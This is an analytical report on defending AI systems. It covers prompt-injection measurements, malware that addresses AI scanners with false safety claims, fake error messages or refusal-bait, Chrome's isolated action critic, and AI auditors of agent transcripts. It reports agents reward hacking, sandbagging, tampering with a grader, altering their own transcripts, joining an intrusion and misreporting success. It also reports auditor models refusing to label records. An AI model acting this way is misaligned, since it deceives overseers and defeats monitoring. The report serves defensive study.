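Developers' own tests can understate how often attacks succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. A 2% miss rate in a developer's test is therefore weak evidence of how often a detector would miss a determined attacker's injections. Meta warns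 in the model card for Prompt Guard 2 that attackers may develop ways to bypass it.

Meta's figures are for a classifier by itself, while Anthropic and OpenAI have published how often attacks succeed against a model or a complete product. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported in August that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed injections into the chat. Attacks succeeded more often through tools and outside content, which injection detectors are meant to screen.

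Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026 and has since superseded, show that safeguards can make injection attacks less successful. VentureBeat reported that in a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

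The safeguards therefore prevented about a quarter of the breaches that a persistent attacker would otherwise have achieved. This fraction is not a classifier's recall, which is measured over individual attacks. The figures show how much a single-attempt test can understate the risk, but not how much harmless material the safeguards blocked. Even without safeguards, the model must have resisted some attacks consistently, because an attacker with an independent 17.8% chance on each try would almost certainly have succeeded within 200 tries.

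## Code that addresses the AI inspecting it for malware

Security companies use language models to help decide whether a program is harmful, alongside older scanners that look for known patterns or run the program in isolation. Malware authors have long designed their code to get through inspection, and some now include text written for the language model.

### Notices to AI reviewers

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, lets customers upload small programs called Workers that run on its servers. Some customers use them to host phishing pages or disguise internet traffic, and Cloudflare uses language models to help sort harmful scripts from harmless ones. In March 2026 its threat research team, Cloudforce One, was investigating a surge of traffic-disguising scripts when it found one full of repetitive notices to AI code reviewers, in several languages, describing the script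 as legitimate and safe. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), published on 29 April, describes the discovery and the experiment that followed.

The notices were in comments, the notes that programmers leave in code to explain it. A computer skips comments when it runs a program, so the notices didn't change what the script did. A language model given the whole file reads the comments along with the code.

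PhantomLint can test whether text is visible without interpreting it, but a model has to interpret a program to decide whether it is malicious. That includes reading whatever the program's author put there for the model to find. The model may then treat a sentence in the file as an instruction, as Ryan Fetterman of the security company Cisco Talos notes in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026).

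The attacker also has a simple goal, which is to change the scanner's one-word verdict. Researchers who hid prompts in their papers similarly needed only a higher score. By contrast, an injected instruction that makes an email assistant steal data has to produce a particular series of actions. Removing the scanner's other permissions would not help, because the attacker only needs its approval.

### What the injected text did

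Cloudforce One took 100 scripts that Cloudflare had already confirmed as malicious or abusive. About half were for phishing, a third were for disguising traffic, and the rest involved file hosting or streaming abuse. The team inserted false assurances of safety into copies of each script, varying the amount and the language, and asked seven language models whether each version was malicious. Cloudflare does not name the models, but describes three as "frontier" models, meaning flagships, and four as cheaper and faster. The table shows the share of scripts each model flagged when the assurances were in English.

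| Model | No injected text | Moderate injection | Heavy injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Cheaper 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Cheaper 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Cheaper 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Cheaper 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

The moderate injection clearly helped the attacker against only one model, whose detection rate fell by 23 percentage points. Another model's rate fell by 5 points, one did not change and the other four flagged more scripts. The heavy injection raised detection for five of the seven models, in one case from 65% to 91%. Average detection across all seven was 68% with no injected text, 67% with the moderate injection and 75% with the heavy one.

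The false assurances often made the models more suspicious, which makes sense because few honest programmers fill a script with promises to AI reviewers that it is harmless. With heavy injection, one of the cheaper models flagged more scripts when the text was in Russian (82%) than when it was in English (68%), and it described the Russian comments as signs of social engineering.

That increase would be less useful if the model also flagged harmless programs with Russian comments. The experiment didn't test this. All 100 scripts were harmful, so a model that called every program malicious would have scored 100%.

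This also makes it hard to interpret the 90% baseline of the model that the injection fooled. On average, the models flagged only 18% of the 33 largest scripts. To reach 90% overall, this model must have flagged at least about 23 of them, even though it had the smallest input limit of the seven and could read only a small part of each script. It may have found real evidence in those parts, or it may have tended to label scripts malicious on little evidence and to reverse that verdict easily.

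### A problem of file size

Cloudflare also grouped the altered scripts by how much of the file the injected text took up. The models flagged 67% of scripts when there was no injected text, but only 53% of the altered scripts in the group with the lowest share. In the groups with the highest shares, they flagged 98% or 99%. Cloudflare concludes that the ratio of comments to code largely determines whether the deception works.

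File size probably explains most of that pattern. The same passage takes up a smaller share of a large file than of a small one, so the lowest group consists mainly of large files, and the models missed most of the large files anyway. The effects are much smaller among scripts of similar size.

| Scripts | Number | No injected text | Light injection | Moderate injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 36 | 94% | 94% | 99% |
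| Second smallest | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Middle | 3 | 71% | 65% | 64% |
| Second largest | 10 | 70% | 70% | 73% |
| Largest | 33 | 18% | 14% | 12% |

Within the largest group, the injected text lowered detection by about 5 points, which may be a real effect. But detection rates for the smallest and largest scripts differed by 76 points even without injected text. Weighted by the number of scripts in each group, overall detection was 67% both with no injected text and with the moderate injection.

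Cloudflare says script size was its most important finding. The largest scripts were mostly ordinary library code (ready-made components that many programs share) with a little malicious code mixed in. Of the 100 scripts, 47 exceeded at least one model's length limit, so the researchers had to shorten them. A model may have missed the malicious code in a shortened script because that code had been cut. Cloudflare reports that models also missed malicious code that did fit, but it does not give separate figures for the two problems.

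### Obeyed, misled or distracted

A model can reach a wrong verdict in several ways. It can follow an injected instruction, such as a command in the file to report it as safe. It can also be misled by false claims about the code. The notices in Cloudflare's experiment mostly made such claims instead of giving commands. Finally, a model can overlook a few malicious lines in a very long file, even if nobody meant to deceive it.

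Training a model to ignore commands in untrusted text should make it less likely to obey them, but it would not necessarily stop the model from believing a false statement, and it would not help with long files. Cloudflare recorded the models' verdicts and stated confidence, which do not show how each mistake happened. However, the results by file size suggest that distraction and shortened files caused far more misses than obedience or deception did.

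*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) also found that false claims in comments had little effect, though it tested whether models could find accidental security flaws rather than malicious code. Thornton wrote 100 short programs with one flaw each, then added comments falsely claiming, for example, that a security team had already approved the code. Eight models reviewed them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The comments changed each model's detection rate by at most 5 percentage points, sometimes upwards, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

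Thornton suggests that AI reviewers of scientific papers are easier to sway than AI reviewers of code because a paper's merit is a matter of judgement, while a security flaw is either in the code or not. Malware may fall between the two. A program that disguises traffic could serve a criminal or an ordinary user who wants privacy, so a claim about its purpose could reasonably affect the verdict.

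His result does not rule out a modest effect. He treats a drop of 5 points as enough to matter in practice, but he calculates that five extra misses among 100 programs would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most of the programs were only 15 to 60 lines long, and he did not test adaptive attacks, which have defeated many injection detectors.

Fetterman reports a larger effect. Cisco Talos collected 84 malware samples containing text addressed to AI analysts. The samples came from four malware families and dated from January 2025 to July 2026. The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, so the typical technique presumably did worse.

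### Malware found elsewhere

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) described a Windows program, apparently an unfinished prototype, containing a message that told AI models to ignore their instructions and report that they had found no malware. The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the message's instructions.

In another case, Koi Security, which checks software packages for malware, found a malicious package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, that posed as a popular programming tool. The package contained a sentence meant to assure AI scanners that the code was legitimate, and Koi's system flagged the package because of that sentence. But The Hacker News reported in December 2025 that the package was still available. It had been on npm since February 2024 and had been downloaded 18,988 times.

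Several attacks from 2026 aim to stop the analysis. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac malware that contains fake system messages about errors and failures, meant to convince an AI analyst that its session has broken down so that it stops. The report links the malware to North Korea with high confidence. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (September 2026) describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The script included a request for dangerous information that models are trained to refuse, apparently so that the model would also refuse to read the rest of the file.

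Neither company reports whether the trick worked. In June, the security company Socket found similar text in malicious Python packages. According to SC Media, Socket judged that the text would not get past conventional detection methods but was a practical trick against systems that rely on a language model first.

These attacks exploit a model's safety training, so a model that refuses dangerous requests more readily could be easier to disable. Cloudflare saw a related failure in its experiment, where heavy injection caused two of the frontier models to return garbled answers or refusals. If the surrounding software blocks a file only when the model labels it "malicious", a refusal lets the file through. The software can avoid this by holding any file that does not receive a clear verdict, but an attacker could then create a backlog for the people who review held files.

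### Cloudflare's recommendations

Cloudflare makes five recommendations but did not test any of them by comparing results before and after the change. It sells security services and carried out the study itself. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because Cloudflare does not name the models. It also lists only seven models, but the 18,400 requests it reports are exactly what eight models would need to judge 23 versions of 100 scripts.

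Its first recommendation is to remove comments before the model reads the code, which it calls "trivial but highly effective". This would remove the notices it studied, but the heavy injection raised detection for most models, so deleting the comments would also delete a useful warning. It also would not have removed the message in the npm package, because the package's author had stored it in the code itself. A scanner could keep the comments from influencing the model and still use the warning by deleting them from the model's copy and using separate software to search them for messages to AI systems.

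Thornton tested removing comments and advises against it because DeepSeek's detection rate fell from 93% to 89%. But DeepSeek also scored 89% on code that had never had comments, and by his own test the drop could easily be chance. Without comments, Claude's rate rose from 94% to 97% and GPT-5.2's from 92% to 96%, so his results are not a strong argument either way.

The second recommendation is to choose which parts of a long file to give the model, prioritizing code specific to that program over standard libraries and introductory text. The results for large scripts show why this is needed, but not how well software could make the selection. An attacker might also disguise malicious code as part of a library.

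Cloudflare also suggests replacing programmer-chosen names in code with neutral ones, since a reassuring name could mislead a model. Its experiment did not vary the names, so it provides no evidence for this.

The fourth recommendation is to ask about a specific kind of abuse, such as phishing, rather than whether a script is abusive in general. Cloudflare says this gives better results but publishes no figures. Thornton provides some indirect support. He ran conventional code-checking tools first and asked the models to verify what the tools had found. Detection rose to 97%, and the models found 27 of the 57 flaws they had previously missed. The test was favourable because he had already confirmed that such tools could detect every flaw in his collection.

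Finally, Cloudflare recommends checking any claim of safety against what the program does. This addresses false claims directly and would also protect honest developers who write notes for AI tools. But if a language model does the checking, it has to read the same hostile file.

A simpler measure, which Cloudflare does not list, is to warn the model that comments are untrusted. In Thornton's tests, when the code had misleading comments, the five commercial models missed 14 flaws that they had found without the comments. With a warning, the number fell to 4. Some of the 14 misses were probably chance, because the same models also found 13 flaws with the comments that they had missed without them.

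Fetterman is optimistic about detection because text meant for a language model has to be readable, so a scanner can always search for it. Searching works well against copied messages but less well against reworded ones. Cisco Talos, for example, found one notice repeated word for word in nine other scripts, from at least four authors.

Check Point Research asks how far anyone should trust a model that reads hostile input and also makes the final decision about it. A security team can keep the final decision from the model by letting it raise alarms but not cancel those from other scanners. Text that fools the model could then hide only malware that the other scanners also missed. However, the model could no longer clear the other scanners' false alarms, which is one of the jobs security teams most want it to do.

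## Chrome's critic: an auditor that does not read the web page

A malware scanner has to read a hostile program to judge it, so the program's author can try to mislead the scanner. An auditor that judges an agent's actions can sometimes avoid this risk. For example, whether an agent should send an email depends largely on what its user asked for, which the auditor can check without opening the web page the agent has been reading.

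Google's User Alignment Critic checks a browsing agent without reading the web page. Nathan Parker of the Chrome security team announced it in December 2025 in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). The agent, built on Google's Gemini models, clicks, types and moves between sites in the user's own browser, where the user may be logged in to email, shops and a bank. Google now calls this browsing feature auto browse. In October 2026, *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* reported that the feature had reached paying subscribers in India (Kanchwala, 2026).

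### One action at a time

Suppose a user asks for a train ticket from Leeds to London on Friday morning. The agent's main model, the planner, reads the railway's page and proposes an action, such as selecting the 9.15 train. Before the browser carries it out, the critic, a separate model also built with Gemini, compares the user's goal with a description of the action, without receiving the page. Selecting a Friday morning train serves the goal, so the critic approves it and the browser clicks.

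Suppose the page includes a passenger review containing an instruction for AI agents to email the user's travel history to a stranger. The planner reads the review along with the timetable, and may obey it and propose the email. The critic never reads the review, so the review's wording can't affect its decision. It compares the request for a train ticket with the proposed email to an unknown address, finds no connection and vetoes the action.

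After a veto, the critic gives the planner feedback and the planner tries again, in this case probably by going back to the timetable. If the vetoes continue, the planner can return control to the user, though Parker does not say after how many.

Because the critic doesn't need to recognise an attack, it could also stop an email that the planner proposed by mistake. It must still interpret the user's request correctly. If the user had also asked the agent to tell a colleague the arrival time, an email would be part of the task, and the critic would have to judge the recipient and contents.

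Parker writes that the critic "has less context, but it also has a simpler job". The missing context matters most when the user's instructions point to something on the web. If someone asks the agent to follow the steps in a shared document, every legitimate action comes from a text the critic can't read. The critic then has to either veto steps the user wanted or approve steps it can't verify.

### The two-model design

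The idea of keeping one model away from untrusted content is older than Chrome's agent. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model without tools reads the emails and web pages.

Ordinary software passes material between the two models and labels each item. To summarise an email, the privileged model sends a request for a summary of item 1. The quarantined model writes the summary, the software stores it as item 2, and the privileged model instructs the software to display item 2 without reading it. Willison allowed the privileged model to read an answer from the quarantined model only if software can check it against a fixed list, such as a list of categories, because such an answer leaves no room for an instruction.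 He called his solution "pretty bad" because it would make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a flaw in this design. Willison (2025) explains it with an example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to look up the address and send the document. But the quarantined model looks up the address, and an instruction in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead. The document would then go to the wrong person even though the plan had not changed.

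DeepMind's system, CaMeL, addresses this with fixed rules. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Bob's address came from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. If the policy allows documents to go only to known addresses, the interpreter can stop and ask the user. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, though, and people stop reading approval requests when they receive too many.

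Parker says both designs partly inspired the critic, but Chrome's design differs from them in two large ways. Chrome's planner reads untrusted pages, presumably because it can't decide what to click without seeing them, so Google isolates the critic instead of the planner. The critic also relies on a language model's judgement where CaMeL applies rules, so it does not have CaMeL's guarantees.

The problem with Bob's address also applies to the critic. If the user asks the agent to send Bob a document and the planner proposes sending it to an address from a contaminated page, the action matches the request. The critic could catch the substitution if it received the source of the address, but Parker does not mention giving it that information.

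The description of an action can also contain free text, such as the body of an email. A hijacked planner could copy text into the description that is meant to mislead the critic. Parker claims only that the web cannot poison the critic "directly", and says that the critic sees no "unfiltered" web content, without describing the filter. Leaving out the email's text would prevent this, but then the critic couldn't check whether the email revealed anything private.

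### The layers around the critic

Chrome also restricts the agent to origins (roughly, website addresses) that are relevant to the task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type, though Google's first version had only the second list. In the ticket example, the user's webmail would be on neither list. A variant of the critic vets each new site before the agent visits it.

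In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show why such limits are needed. They tested whether injected instructions could make five browsing agents copy private data from one site into a page on another. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas did so in 99 of 150 runs, and Perplexity's Comet, running a Gemini model, did so in 100. They did not test Chrome's agent. Its list of sites might not have prevented these leaks, because the user's task involved both sites. The critic would then have had to notice the private data in a comment or form that the user had asked the agent to write.

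Chrome's design also hides embedded frames, such as adverts, if they come from sites unrelated to the task. Iqbal (2026) points out in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that this leaves a gap, because outside companies' scripts often write content straight into the main page, where the browser treats it as the site's own. On 1,270 real pages, the browser's standard method misattributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself.

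Iqbal's alternative isolates the planner. The planner sees one element of the page at a time, so the text of a review cannot influence a decision about a button elsewhere. In his tests, 12.8% of attacks got past this planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional one. The attacks that got past Iqbal's planner could at most produce a request for the user's consent.

Another of Chrome's layers is a classifier that checks every page for injections while the planner works. In a further layer, the agent asks the user to confirm before it opens a banking or medical site or signs in with a saved password, and it tries to pause before making a purchase or sending a message. The user in the ticket example should therefore have a chance to refuse the email even if the critic approved it.

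### Combining classifiers and critics

In June, Google (2026) published security guidance for developers whose agents use WebMCP, a system that lets websites offer tools to AI agents in the browser. It recommends that a classifier scan the page and the tools' descriptions before any tool runs, and then scan what each tool returns. If the classifier finds an injection in a tool's output, the agent should receive an error message instead of the output.

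A critic should check each tool call against the user's request before it runs. It can also check that the agent passes on personal information only when the task requires it. Classifiers and critics complement each other because they fail in different ways. An attacker can reword an injection to evade a classifier, but the new wording doesn't make sending an unrelated email look like part of buying a ticket.

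WebMCP, however, makes the critic harder to isolate. Google wants the critic to examine the tool's name and arguments, but the website chooses the name, and the same guidance lists tool names among the places where attackers can hide instructions. A critic that reads tool names is no longer fully isolated from the site, so it relies on the classifier to screen them first.

Injection detectors often raise false alarms on web pages, as they do elsewhere. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on pages built around injections that Perplexity's browsing agent had encountered, and on clean copies of the same pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general models, wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages, and such errors would add up as an agent moved from page to page. A small detector trained on similar pages wrongly flagged only 1% to 7%.

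### A similar checker with published results

Google does not appear to have published any figures for the critic, and there appear to be no independent tests of it. Parker says that Google continually attacks its own agent and uses the success rate to guide improvements, but does not give the rate. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, tells Google's business customers that the critic "vetoes the action instantly" if an attack tries to hijack the agent. This describes the intended behaviour, and the post gives no measurements.

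Anthropic has published results for a similar checker in Claude Code, its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the files and web pages the agent has read. It doesn't see the agent's explanations either, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. A fast first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reviews the flagged actions.

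| Test | First pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Actions beyond what the user authorised missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |

The second pass removed most of the false alarms but missed more of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes does not clearly authorise overwriting the project's history. Chrome's critic has to make the same kind of judgement, and isolating it from the web page doesn't make that easier.

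Still, the results support giving a checker less to read. When Anthropic added the agent's explanations and the material it had read, the checker did worse at catching the unauthorised actions. When the checker saw neither these nor the user's messages, it missed the fewest, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

Some extra context did help. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the checker's miss rate on deliberately difficult attacks fell from 12% to 7%, mostly after Anthropic gave it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Anthropic had seen some of those attacks while making the changes, but the checker also improved on a set that Anthropic had not seen. The browser could perhaps give Chrome's critic similar facts without showing it the page.

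Anthropic also compared the checker with people by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and replacing one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the checker blocked 89%. People working on their own projects might be more careful, but the result is a reason not to rely on Chrome's confirmation requests to catch what the critic misses. The testers also refused less often as requests accumulated, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Chrome's policy of asking only before sensitive steps should help with that.

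In a separate test of the whole system, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. This is weak evidence that the checker works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without it.

### Harm that fits the request

A harmful action can be exactly what the user asked for. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet entered the user's saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. A critic that compared this purchase with the request would have had little reason to object.

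False information can have the same effect. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) considers an agent that reads a false claim about one software product and installs a competing product instead. The installation serves the user's goal, and the claim contains no instruction for a detector to find. A false notice that Friday's cheaper trains were cancelled could make Chrome's agent buy a more expensive ticket, and the critic would see only a ticket for the right journey.

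If the user only asks which train is best, there may be no action for the critic to veto, and an injected instruction can slant the answer, just as it could slant a court's summary of a petition. Chen and colleagues found that agents are especially vulnerable to this. They revised real injections over as many as 64 attempts, using the agent's responses as feedback, and tested them on seven models without a critic. The table shows how often the attacks eventually succeeded against three of those models.

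| Model | Attacks that changed only the answer | Attacks that required an action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 84% |

A critic could reduce the figures in the right-hand column but would not affect those in the middle one. Chrome's injection classifier is better placed than the critic to catch a slanted answer because it reads the page, but Parker describes it as blocking actions and doesn't say whether it also blocks answers.

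## AI auditors reading the records of other AI agents

Chrome's critic checks each action before the browser carries it out. An auditor can also work afterwards from a transcript, the full record of what an AI agent read, wrote and did during a task. By then it is too late to stop the agent, but the auditor can compare the agent's account of its work with what it did and look for patterns that appear only across several actions.

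### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they investigated.

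They had six days on OpenAI's premises and access to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Most of the transcripts were many millions of tokens long. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading. Even if each transcript were only that long, one person would need more than 30 working years to read them all.

The investigators therefore left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents, which often managed teams of other agents, searched for patterns and picked out a few passages for the investigators to read. OpenAI raised the usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of free credit, or roughly $300 per transcript, though some of it paid for analysing the message board.

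The analysts made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Their work was difficult to check because they wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow, and they often failed to highlight the most important findings.

Some agents had also altered their own transcripts to show different commands from the ones they had run. The analysts found 96 such alterations but missed several that the investigators knew about, including one by the agent that had started the message board. The investigators' estimate that about 7% of transcripts contained such alterations is therefore probably too low.

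GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another analyst review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

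Finally, Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the analysts were misleading them on purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and those agents had cooperated in activity they knew was unwanted. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but are not confident they would have detected any.

They believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. They also say that, without AI, an investigation like theirs would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. Both claims are plausible, but neither establishes how often the analysts were wrong, which can be measured only if someone knows the right answers in advance.

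### Transcripts with known answers

METR (2025) had released a collection of transcripts for this purpose the previous October, called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). It contains 10,919 records of agents built on 21 models, working on software and research tasks. Most of the labelled misbehaviour is either reward hacking or sandbagging. Reward hacking means exploiting a task or its scoring in a way the person who set it did not intend, for example by editing the scoring program. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability.

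METR found only 103 transcripts of agents reward hacking without being told to, and no natural examples of the most serious kinds of sandbagging. It therefore instructed models to misbehave, which produced 1,505 more transcripts. All the sandbagging in these came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model often mentioned its instructions while reasoning, so METR had another model edit those mentions out. The edits make Claude appear to be sabotaging the task on its own initiative.

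People also confirmed that 1,014 transcripts were harmless. METR presumes that another 8,229 are harmless, but estimates that about 6% of those labels are wrong. An auditor that correctly flagged the mislabelled transcripts would appear to be raising false alarms, so METR measured its auditors only on transcripts that people had reviewed.

The auditors were general language models with written instructions. METR's software split each transcript into chunks and repeated the first five messages in every chunk, so that each chunk included the task. The auditor gave a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. METR reports results at a threshold where the auditor wrongly flags 5% of the harmless transcripts, which is about as many false alarms as METR's staff could check during an evaluation. At that threshold, the best auditors caught 87% of the transcripts with reward hacking and 78% of those with sandbagging.

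The auditors missed some blatant cases. One agent was supposed to make a program run faster but instead tampered with the clock that timed it. The auditor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave this transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had made valid improvements without interfering with the timing. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, the AI auditors also failed to flag a few obvious cases of reward hacking that staff found by other means.

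METR also tested the auditor without access to the agent's reasoning. It caught reward hacking about as well, since reward hacking usually leaves evidence in the code. Sandbagging was harder to catch, because a deliberate mistake may look the same as an honest one unless the agent has written down its intention. So although Claude Code's checker can work without the agent's explanations, an auditor looking for sandbagging needs the agent's reasoning. This carries a risk, as reading such reasoning may have led the analysts in the Hugging Face case to sympathise with the agents.

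The 78% probably overstates how well these auditors would detect sandbagging in practice. METR says its prompted examples were often obvious, and that a capable model could imitate a weaker one. There might then be no evidence in any single transcript, and an auditor would have to compare the model's results across many tasks to notice anything wrong.

### The same test with newer models

A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated METR's test, citing the doubts in the Hugging Face report. It used two of METR's original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

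Reward hacking detection had therefore improved on METR's 87%, while sandbagging detection had barely changed. This is what one would expect if some transcripts contain no sign of the sandbagging, since even a better auditor would miss those cases. The comparison is rough because there are so few natural examples of reward hacking that a handful of transcripts can shift the result by several points. METR also made only 7,179 of the transcripts public, so the two tests may have covered different ones.

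OpenAI's o3 was building a system to solve a programming problem when it discovered that it shared some software with the grader. It changed the scoring function so that every answer would pass, and had explained in its reasoning that this would give it a perfect score. All the auditors recognised this case, but Hall and Thompson found that auditors missed some less clear-cut ones.

MALT's agents were working on test tasks, so Hall and Thompson added a second dataset of risky things that agents had done for real users.

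Hall and Thompson also tried to use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 as auditors, but both models refused to label the transcripts. They suspect that different wording would have avoided the refusals, but they kept METR's instructions almost unchanged so that the results would be comparable. This left Opus 4.8 as the only Anthropic model in the test. The Hugging Face investigators had a similar problem with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters, until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters. Records of misconduct contain a lot of the material that models are trained to avoid and filters are built to block, so an organisation should check that its chosen auditor will process such records before it needs one in an emergency.

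Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of bad behaviour. Lowering the threshold to catch more real cases also produces more false alarms for people to read. They consider the same models "extremely useful" for estimating how common a kind of behaviour is.

### From flags to a rate

An auditor can be wrong about many individual transcripts and still give a good estimate of the overall rate, provided that its recall and false-positive rate are known. The transcripts it flags are the real problems it catches plus the harmless ones it wrongly flags:

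flagged rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate reads 10,000 transcripts and flags 800 of them, or 8%. The true rate is (8 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 4%, which means 400 transcripts contain the problem. The auditor caught 320 of those, missed 80, and also flagged 480 of the 9,600 harmless transcripts. Only 40% of the flagged transcripts contain a real problem, but the estimate of 4% is still correct.

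The estimate is sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate were 6%, the same 8% flag rate would imply a true rate of 2.7%. An error in recall matters less here. With 70% recall instead of 80%, the estimate would be 4.6%.

This limits what an organisation can learn by having the auditor read more transcripts. If the organisation measured the false-positive rate on about 1,000 harmless transcripts, roughly the number in MALT, a result of 5% would be consistent with a real rate between about 4% and 6.5%. The true rate of misbehaviour in the example could then be from about 2% to 5%, however many transcripts the auditor read. To narrow the range, people would have to label more harmless transcripts by hand.

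Changes over time are easier to estimate. If the flagged rate rose from 8% to 11% with the same auditor, the true rate would have risen by 3 / 0.75, or 4 percentage points. A false-positive rate of 6% would give almost the same answer, because subtracting one rate from the other cancels most of the false alarms. This works only if the auditor's error rates stay the same, and they might not if the agents start doing different work or writing longer transcripts.

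Rates measured on MALT may not apply elsewhere. DataSentinel, an injection detector, had a low false-positive rate on short texts but not on long ones. An organisation should therefore measure its auditor on a random sample of its own transcripts, including some that the auditor didn't flag. It also can't take the true rate of problem behaviour from MALT, because METR chose many of the transcripts for looking suspicious.

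The correction also needs an auditor that can tell good transcripts from bad ones reasonably well. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested auditors on a harder task than MALT does, which was to find sabotage somewhere in the record of a whole research project. After 90 minutes, the auditors would have rated a sabotaged transcript as more suspicious than an honest one only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The equivalent figure for METR's best auditor on sandbagging was 91%.

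At one threshold, the auditors in the sabotage study caught 51% of the sabotage and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest work. If only 1% of projects involved sabotage, about 1.6% of the flagged ones would be real cases. Such an auditor is also poor at estimating the overall rate of sabotage, because its recall is only 20 points higher than its false-positive rate. A one-point error in the false-positive rate would shift the estimate by about five points, compared with 1.3 points in the earlier example, where the gap was 75 points.

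*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) applied AI auditors to 8,600 real sessions between people and coding agents. In around 2% of sessions, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. For example, one agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that it couldn't convert.

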